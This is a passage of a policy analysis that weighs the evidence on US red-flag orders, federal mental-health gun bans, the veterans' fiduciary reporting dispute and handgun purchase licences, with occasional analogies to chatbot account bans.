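Police also arrested the respondent at the same time in 15.5 per cent of cases and used an involuntary psychiatric hold in 22.7 per cent. People in jail have little opportunity to be arrested again, but the researchers kept counting their time unless they died or left the state.

Gun violence fell about as much among the 341 respondents whose files recorded a gun removal (a ratio of 0.21) as among the 338 whose files did not (0.20). If removing guns caused the improvement, the first group should have improved more. Some of the 338 probably gave up guns that nobody recorded, which may hide a difference. Pear and colleagues suggest that the order itself may have a "chilling" effect, or may prompt people to deal with their problems. The same pattern would appear if the crises were already passing.

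Results from other states give more reason for doubt. *Arrests among extreme risk protection order respondents in Washington State* (Schleimer, Asa and colleagues, 2025) followed 488 people. Their arrest rate per 1,000 person-days was 0.72 in the year before the order, 1.07 while it was in force and 0.46 in the year after. The rate was therefore about 50 per cent higher during the order than in the year before, in a state whose law and typical cases resemble California's. Earlier studies found that the share of respondents arrested rose in Indiana and stayed the same in Connecticut. California's result may reflect better implementation, but it is the exception, and the present evidence does not show that the orders prevent crime.

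Statewide studies are also inconclusive. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Red Flag Laws May Reduce the Growing Burden of Firearm Homicides* reports that Florida's gun homicide rate was 11 per cent lower than expected from 2019 to 2021. But Florida passed its red-flag law as part of a larger act on gun safety, school safety and mental health, so the red-flag provisions may not have caused the lower rate. The fall in shootings that Rochford and Ashok found in Massachusetts is even harder to attribute to orders, because Everytown counts only 44 petitions there from 2018 to 2021. Rochford and Ashok suspect that other factors contributed.

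### Threatened mass shootings

Ninety-seven of the 683 Californian cases, or 14 per cent, involved a threat to shoot several people. Everytown cites a six-state study in which 10 per cent of petitions involved threats against three or more people, most often at schools. It also cites a study of 21 Californian cases in which petitioners sought orders to prevent a mass shooting and no violence followed.

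That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because most people who threaten a mass shooting never carry one out. If one in 100 would, there is an 81 per cent chance that none of 21 would have done so, even with no orders at all. If one in 20 would, the chance is still 34 per cent. *Extreme risk protection orders to prevent mass shootings*, from the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention, concludes that research indicates orders can prevent such attacks, but these cases don't support going that far.

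The best argument for using red-flag orders to prevent violence is that attackers often reveal their plans. In a federal study of school attacks from 2008 to 2017, at least one other person knew of the plan in 77 per cent of cases. An order also lets police act when they have no grounds for arrest, and it can cover guns that the dangerous person does not own. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Restraining Order Granted Against Father Whose Son Had Made Credible Threats* (2026) describes a case in Anaheim, California, where police sought an order against a father whose adult son had threatened to shoot up a high school. The son was already banned for life from having guns, but he lived with his father.

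### Domestic-violence orders and surrender

Research on gun bans tied to domestic-violence restraining orders, which are better studied than red-flag orders, shows how much enforcement matters. Federal law bans gun possession by people under certain domestic-violence restraining orders. According to Napoletano, RAND's 2026 review finds moderate evidence that such bans reduce killings of intimate partners, both overall and with guns. The evidence is stronger where the law also requires people to surrender their guns.

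A background check stops only the next purchase, but most red-flag respondents already own guns. In California, 76 per cent had one at the time of the crisis. The state requires people under these orders to give up their guns within 24 hours and prove it to the court within 48, according to Giffords' *Implementing Gun Laws in California*. Yet only half of the files in the arrest study recorded a removal. The ban on buying seems to have worked much better, since state records show no respondent buying or trying to buy a gun while an order was in force. A chatbot company can close an account without relying on the user to comply, though the user may still go elsewhere.

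### The due process dispute

Critics object that the state takes the right away before hearing the respondent, and that it acts on a prediction rather than a proven crime. Ballotpedia quotes the NRA's complaint that rights disappear "merely on the say-so of someone else". *Red Flag Laws*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that orders can be legitimate with the right safeguards. It would let only police start a case, allow ex parte hearings only on proof of necessity, and require clear, convincing and corroborated evidence. Respondents would have a right to counsel and to cross-examine witnesses.

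Blocher and Charles (2020), in *Firearms, Extreme Risk, and Legal Design*, reply that the basic procedure fits existing doctrine. Courts already restrain people because of what they may do, through civil commitment and domestic-violence orders. The Supreme Court has also allowed governments to act before a full hearing in many settings, including seizing a debtor's property and ending disability benefits. Under the usual test, from the disability case *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court weighs what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how far more procedure would reduce that risk, and what the government would lose by waiting. An ex parte gun order does well on this test because the person loses access to guns for weeks, a judge has reviewed the evidence, and delay could lead to a death.

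The reply is persuasive for a short order with a prompt hearing, but less so when the consequences outlast the order. One woman in the interview study had received a temporary order after threatening to harm herself, and the judge later threw the case out. She told the interviewers that landlords and an employer had rejected her after finding the order in background checks. Most of the 24 interviewees did not believe their orders had prevented violence, though two did, and none reported that the process had connected them to treatment. The interviewees were volunteers, 14 per cent of those whose invitations were delivered, so the interviews can't show how common such harms are. Indiana has allowed former respondents to ask for expungement since 2025, which seems a cheap remedy.

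A five-year order also needs stronger justification than a one-year order, and a respondent without a lawyer will have trouble demanding it. Even so, red-flag respondents have more protection than chatbot users, who can lose access without a hearing, as happened in *Doe v. OpenAI*.

### What *Rahimi* decided

The Supreme Court has not ruled on a red-flag law. Its closest case is *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), in which prosecutors had charged Zackey Rahimi under the federal ban on gun possession by people subject to domestic-violence orders. A federal appeals court held the ban unconstitutional in 2023, and the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to one, with Justice Clarence Thomas dissenting. According to SCOTUSblog's summary of the holding, the government may temporarily disarm a person once a court has found that the person poses a credible threat to someone else's physical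 safety.

The majority relied on old surety laws, which made people who seemed likely to do harm post a bond, and old "going armed" laws, which punished people who menaced others with weapons. This reasoning helps the legal case for red-flag laws because they, like surety laws, rest on predictions of harm.

But Rahimi's order followed notice and a hearing, as ABA Journal notes, so the case did not test whether a judge may disarm someone before a hearing. It also did not settle whether the government may disarm people who endanger only themselves. In the arrest study, 13 per cent of cases involved threats of self-harm alone. Rahimi also had to show that the ban was invalid in every possible application, a very hard standard to meet. American Constitution Society's *United States v. Rahimi* reports Justice Neil Gorsuch's warning that challenges to particular applications may raise harder questions.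 The due process objection is still open because the ruling concerned the Second Amendment.

### Courts and states since

Connecticut and Indiana courts rejected constitutional challenges to their states' red-flag laws before 2020. Two New York trial judges ruled against New York's law in December 2022 and April 2023, before *Rahimi*, but petitions there have risen every year since. In March 2026 a federal court in Maryland quoted Blocher and Charles on pre-hearing seizures in *Willey v. Brown*, a challenge to Maryland's law that grew out of zoning disputes, according to Pepperdine Caruso School of Law's *Professor Jacob Charles Cited in United States District Court*.

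Some states have expanded red-flag laws while others have restricted them. In November 2025 nearly 63 per cent of Maine's voters approved a red-flag law that lets relatives petition for an order. New Mexico now requires respondents to hand over their guns as soon as they receive an order, and California is testing petitions by district attorneys in four counties. In May 2025 Montana barred local governments from adopting policies that would enforce red-flag orders. Texas, Oklahoma, Tennessee, West Virginia and Wyoming also block or restrict the orders.

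## Gun prohibitions based on mental health records

The federal mental health prohibition applies automatically to anyone with a qualifying hospital commitment or court finding, and it lasts for life unless the person wins back the right to own guns. A red-flag order, by contrast, requires a judge to find that a particular person is dangerous now. The federal ban probably reduces gun crime a little among the people it covers, but it covers a great many people who would never have harmed anyone and misses many who do.

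### Who the ban covers

Congress wrote the ban into the Gun Control Act of 1968, after the assassinations of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy. The provision, 18 U.S.C. 922(g)(4), bars two groups from having guns: people with a formal finding that they are a "mental defective", in the statute's wording, and people with a commitment to a mental institution. Congress defined neither term. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun law, supplied definitions only in 1997. According to ATF's *Revising Definitions of “Adjudicated as a Mental Defective”* (2026), a proposal to rewrite them, the 1997 rule covers people in these situations:

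- A court, board or other lawful authority has found that a mental condition makes them a danger to themselves or others.
- Such an authority has found that they lack the mental capacity to manage their own affairs.
- A criminal court has found them insane, or a military court has found them incompetent to stand trial or not responsible for mental reasons.
- A lawful authority has formally committed them to a psychiatric hospital.

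Neither a diagnosis, a voluntary admission nor a stay for observation triggers the federal ban. Some states go further. Hawaii, for example, bars anyone who has ever been diagnosed with a significant behavioural, emotional or mental disorder from having a gun, unless a doctor documents that the disorder no longer affects them.

Involuntary commitment is much rarer than it was when Congress passed the law. In the 1960s nearly one in ten adults with a serious mental illness lived in a state psychiatric hospital. Today about 1 per cent of the 11.4 million such adults are involuntarily committed in a year, according to *Gun-Related and Other Violent Crime After Involuntary Commitment and Short-Term Emergency Holds* (Swanson, Tong and colleagues, 2020). Short emergency holds, usually of up to 72 hours, are more than five times as common. As of 2016, 22 states restricted gun access after a hold,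 at least temporarily.

### How records reach gun dealers

For the ban's first 25 years, a person with a disqualifying history could often buy a gun by not mentioning it. The Brady Act of 1993 required licensed dealers to run background checks, and the national database for those checks opened in 1998. Many states then sent it few mental health records, partly because of privacy concerns and partly because their hospitals, courts and police did not share data.

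The gap became a national issue in 2007. A Virginia court had found Seung-Hui Cho dangerous and ordered him to have outpatient treatment, but the state was reporting only inpatient commitments. Cho passed background checks, bought guns and killed 32 people at Virginia Tech. Congress responded with a 2008 law that paid states to report records and required states that took the money to let people apply to have their gun rights restored.

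The database held about 300,000 mental health records in 2007 and about 3 million by the end of 2013 (Swanson, McGinty and colleagues, 2015, *Mental illness and reduction of gun violence and suicide*). By the end of 2024 it held 7.9 million, nearly a quarter of all its entries.

More than 99 per cent of the mental health records on file by 2013 had never led to a refused sale. In Virginia, the number of these records rose from 105,782 in 2008 to 292,025 in 2017, while refusals rose from 15 to 488. Some people on file never wanted a gun, and the check may have deterred others from trying to buy one. Others could buy from a private seller without a federal check or use a gun already in the house.

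### A ban without an end date

The federal ban does not expire, so people can regain their gun rights only by applying for restoration. In Virginia a person petitions a court, which considers treatment, rehabilitation and public safety. Someone who also has a felony conviction must first ask the governor to restore their civil rights.

In *Firearm Disqualification and Rights Restoration Among Adults with Mental Illness in Virginia*, Swanson, Easter and colleagues (2025) found that only 261 of 53,939 people with a reported mental health disqualification, or about one in 200, had regained their gun rights. Nobody knows how many of the others applied, gave up or never heard of the procedure for restoring them. The researchers see little if any evidence to justify an indefinite ban after a single commitment.

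Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the Constitution allows a lifetime gun ban based on a past psychiatric commitment. In 2016 the Sixth Circuit held that a Michigan man with one old commitment had a viable Second Amendment claim against the ban. The Third Circuit ruled in 2019 that people with a commitment fall outside the amendment's protection, and in 2020 the Ninth Circuit upheld the ban because of research on suicide risk. The Supreme Court's decision in *Rahimi* does not clearly settle the dispute, because it approved temporarily disarming a person whom a court had found to be a threat. The Justice Department has proposed a process for barred people to regain gun rights, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *The Department of Justice Proposed Rule to Restore Firearms Rights*.

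### Does the ban reduce violent crime?

Most of the research comes from one group, led by Jeffrey Swanson of Duke University, who also led the four-state study of red-flag orders. The group has studied Connecticut, Florida and Virginia.

#### Connecticut

Connecticut began sending its mental health records to the database in 2007, so the researchers could compare crime before and after. They linked state records from 2002 to 2009 on 23,292 adults who had been hospitalized with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or major depression, which these studies call serious mental illness. They compared patients whose records disqualified them from having guns with patients who had entered hospital only voluntarily and had kept their gun rights.

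Before reporting of mental health records began in 2007, the ban did not reduce violent crime. Afterwards, the yearly risk of violent crime among disqualified patients without criminal records fell from 6.7 to 3.9 per cent, according to the 2015 review by Swanson and colleagues. Among voluntary patients it fell from 5.9 to 3.9 per cent. The review gives the first fall as 53 per cent, but a fall from 6.7 to 3.9 is only 42 per cent. The 3.9 for disqualified patients is probably a misprint for about 3.1, which would match the 53 per cent, the statement that the disqualified group ended slightly below the voluntary group, and the estimate that reporting prevented 14 violent crimes a year.

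The reduction was only 14 violent crimes because the ban covered just 1,118 people, about 7 per cent of the patients without disqualifying criminal records. Those patients committed 598 violent crimes instead of an expected 612. The review describes this as a fall of less than half of 1 per cent, though 14 out of 612 is 2.3 per cent. The ban made no difference among patients with disqualifying criminal records.

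Even the figure of 14 may be too high. The researchers counted all violent crime, most of which does not involve a gun. If the 53 per cent figure is right, risk in the disqualified group fell nearly 30 per cent further than the trend among voluntary patients would predict. Losing access to guns is unlikely to have caused that extra drop on its own, so something else probably changed for the disqualified patients.

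#### Florida

*Gun Violence, Mental Illness, And Laws That Prohibit Gun Possession* (2016) covers 81,704 adults with the same diagnoses in Miami-Dade and Pinellas counties from 2002 to 2011. Their arrest rate for violent crime was 1,687.5 per 100,000 a year, against 906.3 in a comparison group, according to the medical news site Healio (2016). But only 13 per cent of their violent crimes involved guns, compared with 24 per cent in a similar population from the same area, according to Duke Health's *Study of 81,000 Adults Examines Mental Illness, Gun Violence and Suicide*. Multiplying these figures gives about 220 arrests for gun violence per 100,000 a year in each group.

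Sixty-two per cent of the gun-crime arrests in the study involved people who were already barred from having a gun. An unenforced ban can't prevent much, so this figure is stronger evidence about enforcement than about whether the ban covers the right people.

A 2020 follow-up on 77,048 of these people compared commitments with short emergency holds, which did not affect gun rights in Florida at the time. Swanson and colleagues found a higher risk of arrest for gun violence after a short hold, but not after a commitment. We would expect this if the ban worked, but it is weak evidence because committed patients probably also got longer treatment, and there were few of them. The published percentages imply about 2,800 committed patients. At the sample's average rate, only about 25 of them would have been arrested for gun violence over the six or seven years of follow-up.

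#### Virginia

The 2025 Virginia study is the best of the three because it is larger and separates gun crime from other violence. It followed 128,090 adults with a serious mental illness and at least one psychiatric hospital stay between 1998 and 2015. Fifty-five per cent had a gun-disqualifying record at some point, for mental health reasons, criminal reasons or both.

Among people disqualified from having guns only because of their mental health records, arrests for violent gun crime fell from about 57 per 100,000 a year before the ban to about 37 during it, a drop of 35.9 per cent. Arrests for violence without a gun did not fall. If treatment, ageing or the end of a crisis explained the drop, both rates should have fallen.

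Some people were legally barred before Virginia had sent their records to the database, so Swanson and colleagues could compare months when a dealer's check would have found the record with months when it would not. The odds of arrest for violent gun crime were about 30 per cent lower in months when the check would have found the record, and this held after adjustment for age, sex, race, previous arrests and hospital stays. The odds of arrest for other violence were slightly higher in those months.

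The main remaining doubt is about timing, because most of the increase in reporting came after 2007 and the study did not adjust for calendar year. If gun crime among people like these was falling faster than other violence for unrelated reasons, the estimated effect of the ban would include some of that fall.

The benefit is also small in absolute terms. A drop from 57 to 37 arrests per 100,000 people means one fewer arrest for violent gun crime for every 5,000 people barred for a year. Arrests undercount crimes, so the true benefit is larger, but almost none of the 5,000 would have been arrested for a violent gun crime that year even without the ban.

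A chatbot company that wanted to ban people with psychiatric commitments would need records like those in the gun background check database, which took decades and federal money to fill.

### Suicide among people under the ban

The Virginia study recorded 1,001 suicides, 330 of them with a gun. People subject to the ban at the time accounted for 175 of the gun suicides, or 53 per cent. In Florida, 50 of 254 suicides involved a gun, and people subject to the ban accounted for 28 per cent of the gun suicides. The Virginia study does not test whether the ban prevents suicide.

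| Virginia, 1998–2015 | No reported disqualification | Reported disqualification |
|---|---|---|
| People | 57,341 | 70,488 |
| Gun suicides | 153 | 175 |
| Suicides by other methods | 248 | 421 |
| Share of suicides with a gun | 38% | 29% |

The last row suggests that the prohibitions offer some protection. Disqualified people had a higher suicide rate, but a smaller share of their suicides involved guns, even though disqualified people were more often men, who are more likely to own guns. The comparison is crude because it includes people barred only for criminal records and doesn't account for when each person became barred.

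The 175 deaths show that the ban's effect depends heavily on what happens to guns people already have. Police in many places had no policy of collecting guns from people who acquired a disqualifying record.

### What happened when people regained their rights

Of the 261 Virginians who regained their gun rights, 38 were arrested for a violent offence over an average of about four years, but only four were arrested for any crime involving a gun. Four died by suicide, two of them with a gun. Seventy-three were involuntarily committed again and 53 acquired a felony record, so many lost their gun rights again. Fifty-four per cent had no further disqualification.

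These results don't settle whether restoring gun rights is safe, because two gun suicides are too few to estimate a rate and the courts had presumably chosen the applicants they thought least risky. But the number of new commitments is a reason to reassess people individually before lifting the ban, as the American Psychiatric Association recommends. Letting the ban lapse automatically after a fixed period would be riskier.

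### How much violence the ban can reach

The most widely cited estimate is that serious mental illness accounts for about 4 per cent of violence. It comes from household surveys of 10,024 people in Baltimore, St Louis and Los Angeles, published in the 1990s. About 7 per cent of people with a serious mental illness and no drug or alcohol problem reported some violence in the past year, compared with 2 per cent of people with neither. The share of violence is small because serious mental illness is uncommon. The surveys counted acts such as shoving and throwing things, so the share for gun violence could differ.

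The ban can affect only a fraction of the 4 per cent of violence attributed to serious mental illness, because most people with such an illness have never been committed. In the Connecticut study, people who had been committed were responsible for only 4 per cent of the violent crime. Multiplying the two figures gives less than 0.2 per cent of all violence. They come from different populations and measure slightly different things, but the true share is very unlikely to exceed 1 per cent. By comparison, alcohol and drug disorders account for an estimated 20 to 25 per cent of violence.

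Estimates of the share of suicides attributable to mental disorders range from 47 to 74 per cent, and suicides make up more than half of American gun deaths. Gun prohibitions based on mental health records therefore have much more potential to prevent suicide than crime, though politicians usually defend them by citing mass shootings.

### Too wide and too narrow

The federal ban is too wide because many of the records that trigger it are weak evidence that a person is dangerous. Many states allow commitment of people who are "gravely disabled", which can mean unable to look after themselves. *Gun Laws and Mental Illness* (McMahon, 2020) describes an Alaskan who had recovered in hospital and whom the trial judge called a "very nice person". The court committed him because his doctor expected him to stop taking his medication. An Indiana court committed a woman who had lived alone and held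 a steady job, after she refused lithium and arrived at hospital in a manic state. Neither had a record of violence, but the ban covers both.

Commitment practice also varies by state. In 2012 the involuntary share of readmissions to state psychiatric hospitals ranged from 26 to 100 per cent. Two people who pose the same risk can therefore end up with different gun rights because they fell ill in different states. Doctors also cannot reliably identify dangerous patients. A study compared 357 emergency patients whom clinicians expected to be violent with a matched group whom they did not. The predictions were only slightly better than chance overall, and no better than chance for women.

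The ban is too narrow because it covers only people who have already been before a court or similar body. A review found that 37 per cent of people with a first episode of psychosis had been violent before they were treated, when no record would exist. About 9 per cent of American adults combine impulsive anger with access to guns, but only one in ten of them has ever been hospitalised for a mental health problem. In the Florida study, 26 per cent of people had been through an involuntary evaluation but could still legally buy a gun.

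Risk also changes over time, which a permanent category can't reflect. On average, studies find violence in 8 per cent of psychiatric outpatients, 13 per cent of discharged inpatients, 23 per cent of emergency patients and 36 per cent of committed patients. These groups partly consist of the same kinds of people at different points in an illness. A short ban that starts with a crisis would fit this pattern better than a lifelong one, as would a red-flag order, which responds to recent conduct.

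### Veterans who needed help with money

The clearest case of a category extending beyond its purpose concerns veterans. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) appoints a fiduciary to manage benefit payments for veterans who can't do so because of injury, illness, disability or age, according to *VA Ends FBI Reporting Policy For Veterans In Fiduciary Program* (2026). The 1997 definition includes people who lack the capacity to manage their own affairs, and ATF confirmed at the time that it covered anyone the VA found incompetent. So from 1998 the VA reported these veterans to the background check database.

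At the end of 2024 the database held 205,685 mental health entries from federal agencies, and the VA had submitted 199,454 of them, or 97 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NICS Reporting of Veterans with Fiduciaries* (2025). The report adds that nobody knows how many of the entries arose from the appointment of a fiduciary. The VA's fiduciary programme had 66,050 veterans in 2023.

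The VA's rules required medical evidence that left no doubt about incompetency, and required staff to decide doubtful cases in the veteran's favour. But that evidence concerned the veteran's ability to handle money. The VA considered whether veterans were dangerous only if they later applied for relief, and it had no duty to help them apply.

Congress stopped most of the reporting in March 2024 by forbidding the VA to spend money on it unless a judge or similar authority had found the veteran dangerous. The VA reported only three people in about the next 15 months. In February 2026 it stopped reporting veterans whose only issue was needing a fiduciary, and said it was working with the FBI to delete the old entries. Because few new reports were being made by then, the 2026 decision mainly affects past records.

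#### The arguments

The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA undoes decades-old wrong and protects Veterans’ Second Amendment rights* argues that the agency had deprived veterans of a constitutional right without a hearing or an adequate finding of danger. The National Council on Disability's *NCD letter to Senate Committee on Veterans Affairs* (2026) argues more broadly that there is "no nexus" between managing money and handling a gun safely, and that linking the two adds to the stigma of needing help. The council, an independent federal agency, takes no position on gun control.

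The other side has two good points. In a letter published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026), Senators Durbin, Murphy, Schiff and Blumenthal reply that the VA found veterans incompetent because of injury or disease, including serious conditions like schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Some of these veterans presumably had dementia or brain injuries, which can make it unsafe for anyone to have a gun. Smoking Gun, a website critical of the gun industry, also points out in *Gun groups applaud VA decision to undercut background check system* that veterans have disproportionately high rates of gun suicide and that the VA did not explain how the change would affect suicide prevention.

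Neither the VA's announcement nor the senators' letter includes the most useful figure, how often the reported veterans harmed themselves or anyone else. Without it, the VA has the better case on procedure, because a finding about someone's finances should not remove a right for life when nobody has asked whether the person is dangerous. But the three reports since 2024 suggest that the government rarely takes these cases to a judge, so a dangerous veteran will probably keep access to guns unless someone seeks a commitment or a red-flag order.

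Deleting an entry does not by itself make possession legal, because the ban comes from the statute and ATF's definition of it. In May 2026, ATF proposed narrowing that definition to people with a serious, general intellectual deficit and dealing with dangerousness under the ban on people who have been committed. The senators object that this goes well beyond the problem with veterans, since a court can find someone dangerous without committing them. Their objection seems right, and a rule excluding findings that concern only benefit payments would have solved the veterans' problem.

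### Do the bans increase fear of mentally ill people?

Fear of mentally ill people is common in the United States. In a 2013 national survey, 46 per cent of Americans said that people with serious mental illness were far more dangerous than the general population. In another survey, 60 per cent thought that a fictional person with symptoms of schizophrenia was likely to be violent, although the description did not mention violence.

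News coverage makes this fear worse. In an American experiment published in 2013, people randomly assigned to read a news story about a mass shooting by a man with mental illness rated people with serious mental illness as more dangerous than a control group did, and wanted more distance from them. Surveys in the former West Germany found the same change in attitudes after two attacks on politicians by people with schizophrenia.

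Neither study tested a gun law. A ban on "mental defectives" could plausibly send the same message as the news story, but few people read statutes, and most probably hear about the ban in coverage of a shooting. The German result also shows that the fear does not depend on American gun law. An experiment could settle the question by giving people the same shooting story with or without a paragraph on the ban and comparing their answers.

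### Do gun owners avoid treatment?

People may stay away from psychiatrists because they fear losing their guns. *Preventing Gun Violence Involving People with Serious Mental Illness* (2013), a summary of the Connecticut research, warns that barring a whole category of people from having guns makes those who want help worry about the consequences of seeking it. The 2015 review raises the same concern about newer state laws, such as New York's requirement that clinicians report patients likely to cause serious harm, but presents it as a risk, not a finding. The fear could affect many people, since about 34 per cent of Americans with a history of mental disorder have access to a gun, almost the same share as among other Americans.

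Owners have little reason for this fear under the federal rule, because voluntary treatment does not bar them from having guns. If anything, the rule gives a patient in crisis a reason to accept voluntary admission before a court orders a commitment. Virginia removed that incentive in 2008 by barring people who agree to enter hospital after a temporary detention order. Some other states also bar people after voluntary treatment. Maryland does so after more than 30 consecutive days as a voluntary patient, and Illinois bars anyone who has been a patient in a mental institution within five years.

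Few owners are likely to know these distinctions, and their doctors may not either. A South Carolina study found that psychiatrists had significant gaps in their knowledge of the laws that remove and restore patients' gun rights. An owner who wrongly believes that any visit to a psychiatrist leads to a ban will act as if it does.

It is hard to measure how many gun owners avoid mental health care for fear of losing their guns. Surveys that recruit through clinics miss the owners who matter most, those who needed care and did not get it. Surveys that rely on volunteers may attract owners with strong views about gun laws. Asking people whether they would avoid care also tends to overstate how many actually have. Some owners probably do stay away, but nobody yet knows whether enough do to outweigh the ban's benefits. A similar fear could discourage people from confiding in a chatbot that might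 report them.

### McMahon's case for repeal

McMahon argues that legislatures should abolish these bans because mental illness is only weakly linked to violence and the bans fail to identify the few patients who are dangerous. McMahon also argues that singling out people with mental illness gives official approval to the false belief that they are dangerous. Employers, landlords and police act on that belief. In one study, landlords were three times as likely to turn away callers who mentioned a history of mental illness, and at least one in four people shot dead by American police in 2017 had a mental health condition. Past violence and substance abuse predict violence better, so McMahon would base bans on those.

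McMahon accepts that preventing suicide is the best justification for the bans, but still rejects it. Most people with mental disorders do not die by suicide, and one attempt to predict which of 1,906 patients would do so did not correctly identify any of the deaths. McMahon also suggests that the bans could raise the risk of suicide by adding to people's shame. McMahon prefers red-flag orders and a voluntary list that people can join to block their own gun purchases.

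This argument has two weak steps. First, it reasons from mental illness in general to commitment. The federal ban does not apply to everyone with a mental illness, and the people it does cover are at considerably higher risk than other patients, even if many of them are harmless. Second, it claims that the law causes the stigma. McMahon documents the harm that stigma does, but relies on court opinions and studies of other subjects, such as same-sex marriage and obesity, to show that laws can create it.

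The strongest evidence against repeal appeared after McMahon wrote. McMahon cites the Connecticut result as evidence that the ban does almost nothing, but the Virginia study found a fall of about a third in violent gun arrests among the people covered, with no fall in other violence. The reply on suicide is also strong. A ban can be justified without predicting which patients will die, because temporarily losing access to guns does most of them little harm and could save the few who would otherwise have used one to kill themselves.

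That reply supports a temporary ban after a crisis that involved danger, but not a lifelong ban or one triggered by financial problems. It would be much weaker for chatbots, since denying accounts to everyone with a psychiatric commitment would impose a similar stigma without removing a lethal method of suicide.

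## Gun purchase licences and minimum ages, and what a chatbot licence would be

The federal mental health ban depends on a dealer's check finding the right record, usually within minutes. A purchase licence moves the check ahead of the sale, makes it slower and applies it to every buyer. Licences probably reduce gun deaths, though by how much is uncertain. Few of the ways they could do so would work for chatbots.

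### How a gun licence works

In an ordinary sale, the dealer may hand over the gun if the background check is unfinished after three business days, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*. Federal law doesn't require private sellers to check buyers, but 21 states and the District of Columbia require checks for most private handgun sales.

Until August 2007, anyone buying a handgun in Missouri, from a shop or a neighbour, first had to apply in person to the local sheriff for a licence that lasted 30 days, according to slides by the gun-policy researcher Webster (2022). Applicants had to give a reason for wanting the licence and be at least 21, with no conviction or pending charge for a serious crime, no dishonourable discharge and no psychiatric commitment, according to *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws* (Bhatt, Wang and colleagues,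 2020). They also could not be known to be "habitually in an intoxicated or drugged condition", which let the sheriff use personal knowledge of the applicant. Some states also require safety training. By 2022 seven states required a licence for every kind of gun, according to *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024).

A licence could save lives in three ways. It screens out people who are barred from having guns, and may do so better than a dealer's check, because state records are more likely to include domestic-violence misdemeanours, stalking offences and restraining orders. It delays people who want a gun in the middle of a crisis. It also discourages people with clean records from buying guns for those who would fail the check (straw purchases), because the buyer has to deal with the police in person.

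The evidence suggests that making handgun buyers wait reduces suicide most among the young. Donohue, Cai and Ravi (2023) studied laws that do this in *Age and Suicide Impulsivity*. In the NBER's digest of that paper, *Impulsivity, Firearm Purchase Delay Laws, and Suicides*, the trend line runs from about 8 per cent fewer suicides at age 20 to about 3 per cent more at 90. Donohue and colleagues also warn that the usual statistical method may have inflated earlier estimates, because it can give wrong results when a law's effect varies between states or over time.

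### Connecticut and Missouri

The best-known evidence comes from Connecticut, which introduced a handgun licence in 1995, and Missouri, which abolished one in 2007. In *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (2022), Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues reviewed the studies that compared each state with a weighted average of other states. The study with the longest follow-up, to 2017, is *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide*, by McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues.

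| Estimated change in the rate of | Connecticut, after adoption | Missouri, after repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Gun homicide | 28% to 40% lower | 47% higher |
| Gun suicide | 15% to 41% lower | 16% to 24% higher |
| Homicide without a gun | No reduction | 18% higher |

The estimate that Connecticut's law cut gun homicides by 40 per cent, from a 2015 study of the law's first ten years, attracted the most criticism. The study compared Connecticut with a mix of states that was mostly Rhode Island, with some Maryland and traces of three others. VerBruggen (2015), in *Did a Connecticut Gun Law Work?*, points out that Rhode Island had an odd spike in killings just after Connecticut's law took effect, which would make Connecticut look better by contrast. VerBruggen also notes that guns account for about two-thirds of Connecticut's murders, so a 40 per cent fall in gun homicides should cut the total by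 about 27 per cent. VerBruggen could see no obvious drop of that size in the state's murder rate relative to the nation's.

NSSF (2015), the gun industry's trade body, objects that the researchers excluded states that already had licences, including Connecticut's most similar neighbours, Massachusetts, New York and New Jersey. States with licences can't show what Connecticut would have been like without one, but excluding them left a poor set of states to choose from. The Independent reported that Connecticut's gun homicide rate also fell faster than the rate across all 39 states without a licence, after adjustment for demography, income and policing. That comparison gives an effect smaller than 40 per cent, and the follow-up to 2017 gives 28 per cent. The law probably reduced gun homicides, but by less than the headline figure.

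The estimate for Missouri also needs to be reduced. Killings without guns rose by 18 per cent after the state abolished its gun licence. Abolishing a licence should not have that effect, so something else was probably making the state more violent. If that factor raised gun killings by the same proportion, the repeal itself raised them by about 25 per cent (1.473 divided by 1.181), not 47.

The suicide results are weaker still. Bhatt and colleagues found that in the four years after the repeal, gun suicides among Missourians aged 19 to 24 were 21.8 per cent higher than predicted, at 7.8 per 100,000 instead of 6.4. But suicides by other methods were lower than predicted, at 6.9 instead of 7.5, so total suicides were only about 6 per cent higher. Among those aged 14 to 18, gun suicides were 5 per cent lower than predicted.

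The changes in Connecticut and Missouri don't show the effect of licensing alone. Connecticut raised its handgun purchase age to 21 in the same set of measures that introduced its licence, and Missouri's minimum age of 21 ended along with its licence requirement.

### Evidence from more states

Siegel's broader study compares homicide rates in 48 states from 1976 to 2022 and covers licences that apply to all guns. Under these laws, gun homicide rates were 18.3 per cent lower than expected, with a confidence interval from 1.9 to 32.0 per cent. Homicides without a gun did not change significantly, as one would expect if the licences caused the lower gun homicide rates. Universal background checks without a licence made no measurable difference.

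Siegel suggests that licences do better because applicants usually deal with the police in person and the police search state records. Enforcement probably matters too. Degli Esposti and colleagues note that opponents of Washington's background check law held an "I will not comply" rally, and many county law enforcement officials in Colorado said they would not enforce that state's law.

The result still depends on seven states. In about half of them, homicide trends already differed somewhat from those in the rest of the country before the law passed, so an older trend may account for part of the 18 per cent. The method also resembles the one that Donohue and colleagues criticise. Siegel cites an earlier study of urban counties that found a reduction of 11 per cent.

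RAND announced in January 2026 that it is now more confident that licences may reduce total and gun homicides. Napoletano reports that RAND still grades this evidence as only "limited", and gives the same grade to the evidence on mass shootings. In 2020 RAND had already found limited evidence that licences reduce suicides among adults. A 10 to 20 per cent reduction in gun homicides seems a reasonable reading of the evidence, with the estimates for Connecticut and Missouri at the optimistic end.

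### Minimum ages and youth suicide

Federal law bars licensed dealers from selling handguns to anyone under 21. Private sellers may sell them to people aged 18 to 20 unless the state forbids it, and federal law does not require them to check a buyer's age. The researcher Fridel told Theravive, a mental-health website, that states therefore need universal background checks or licences to enforce their age limits.

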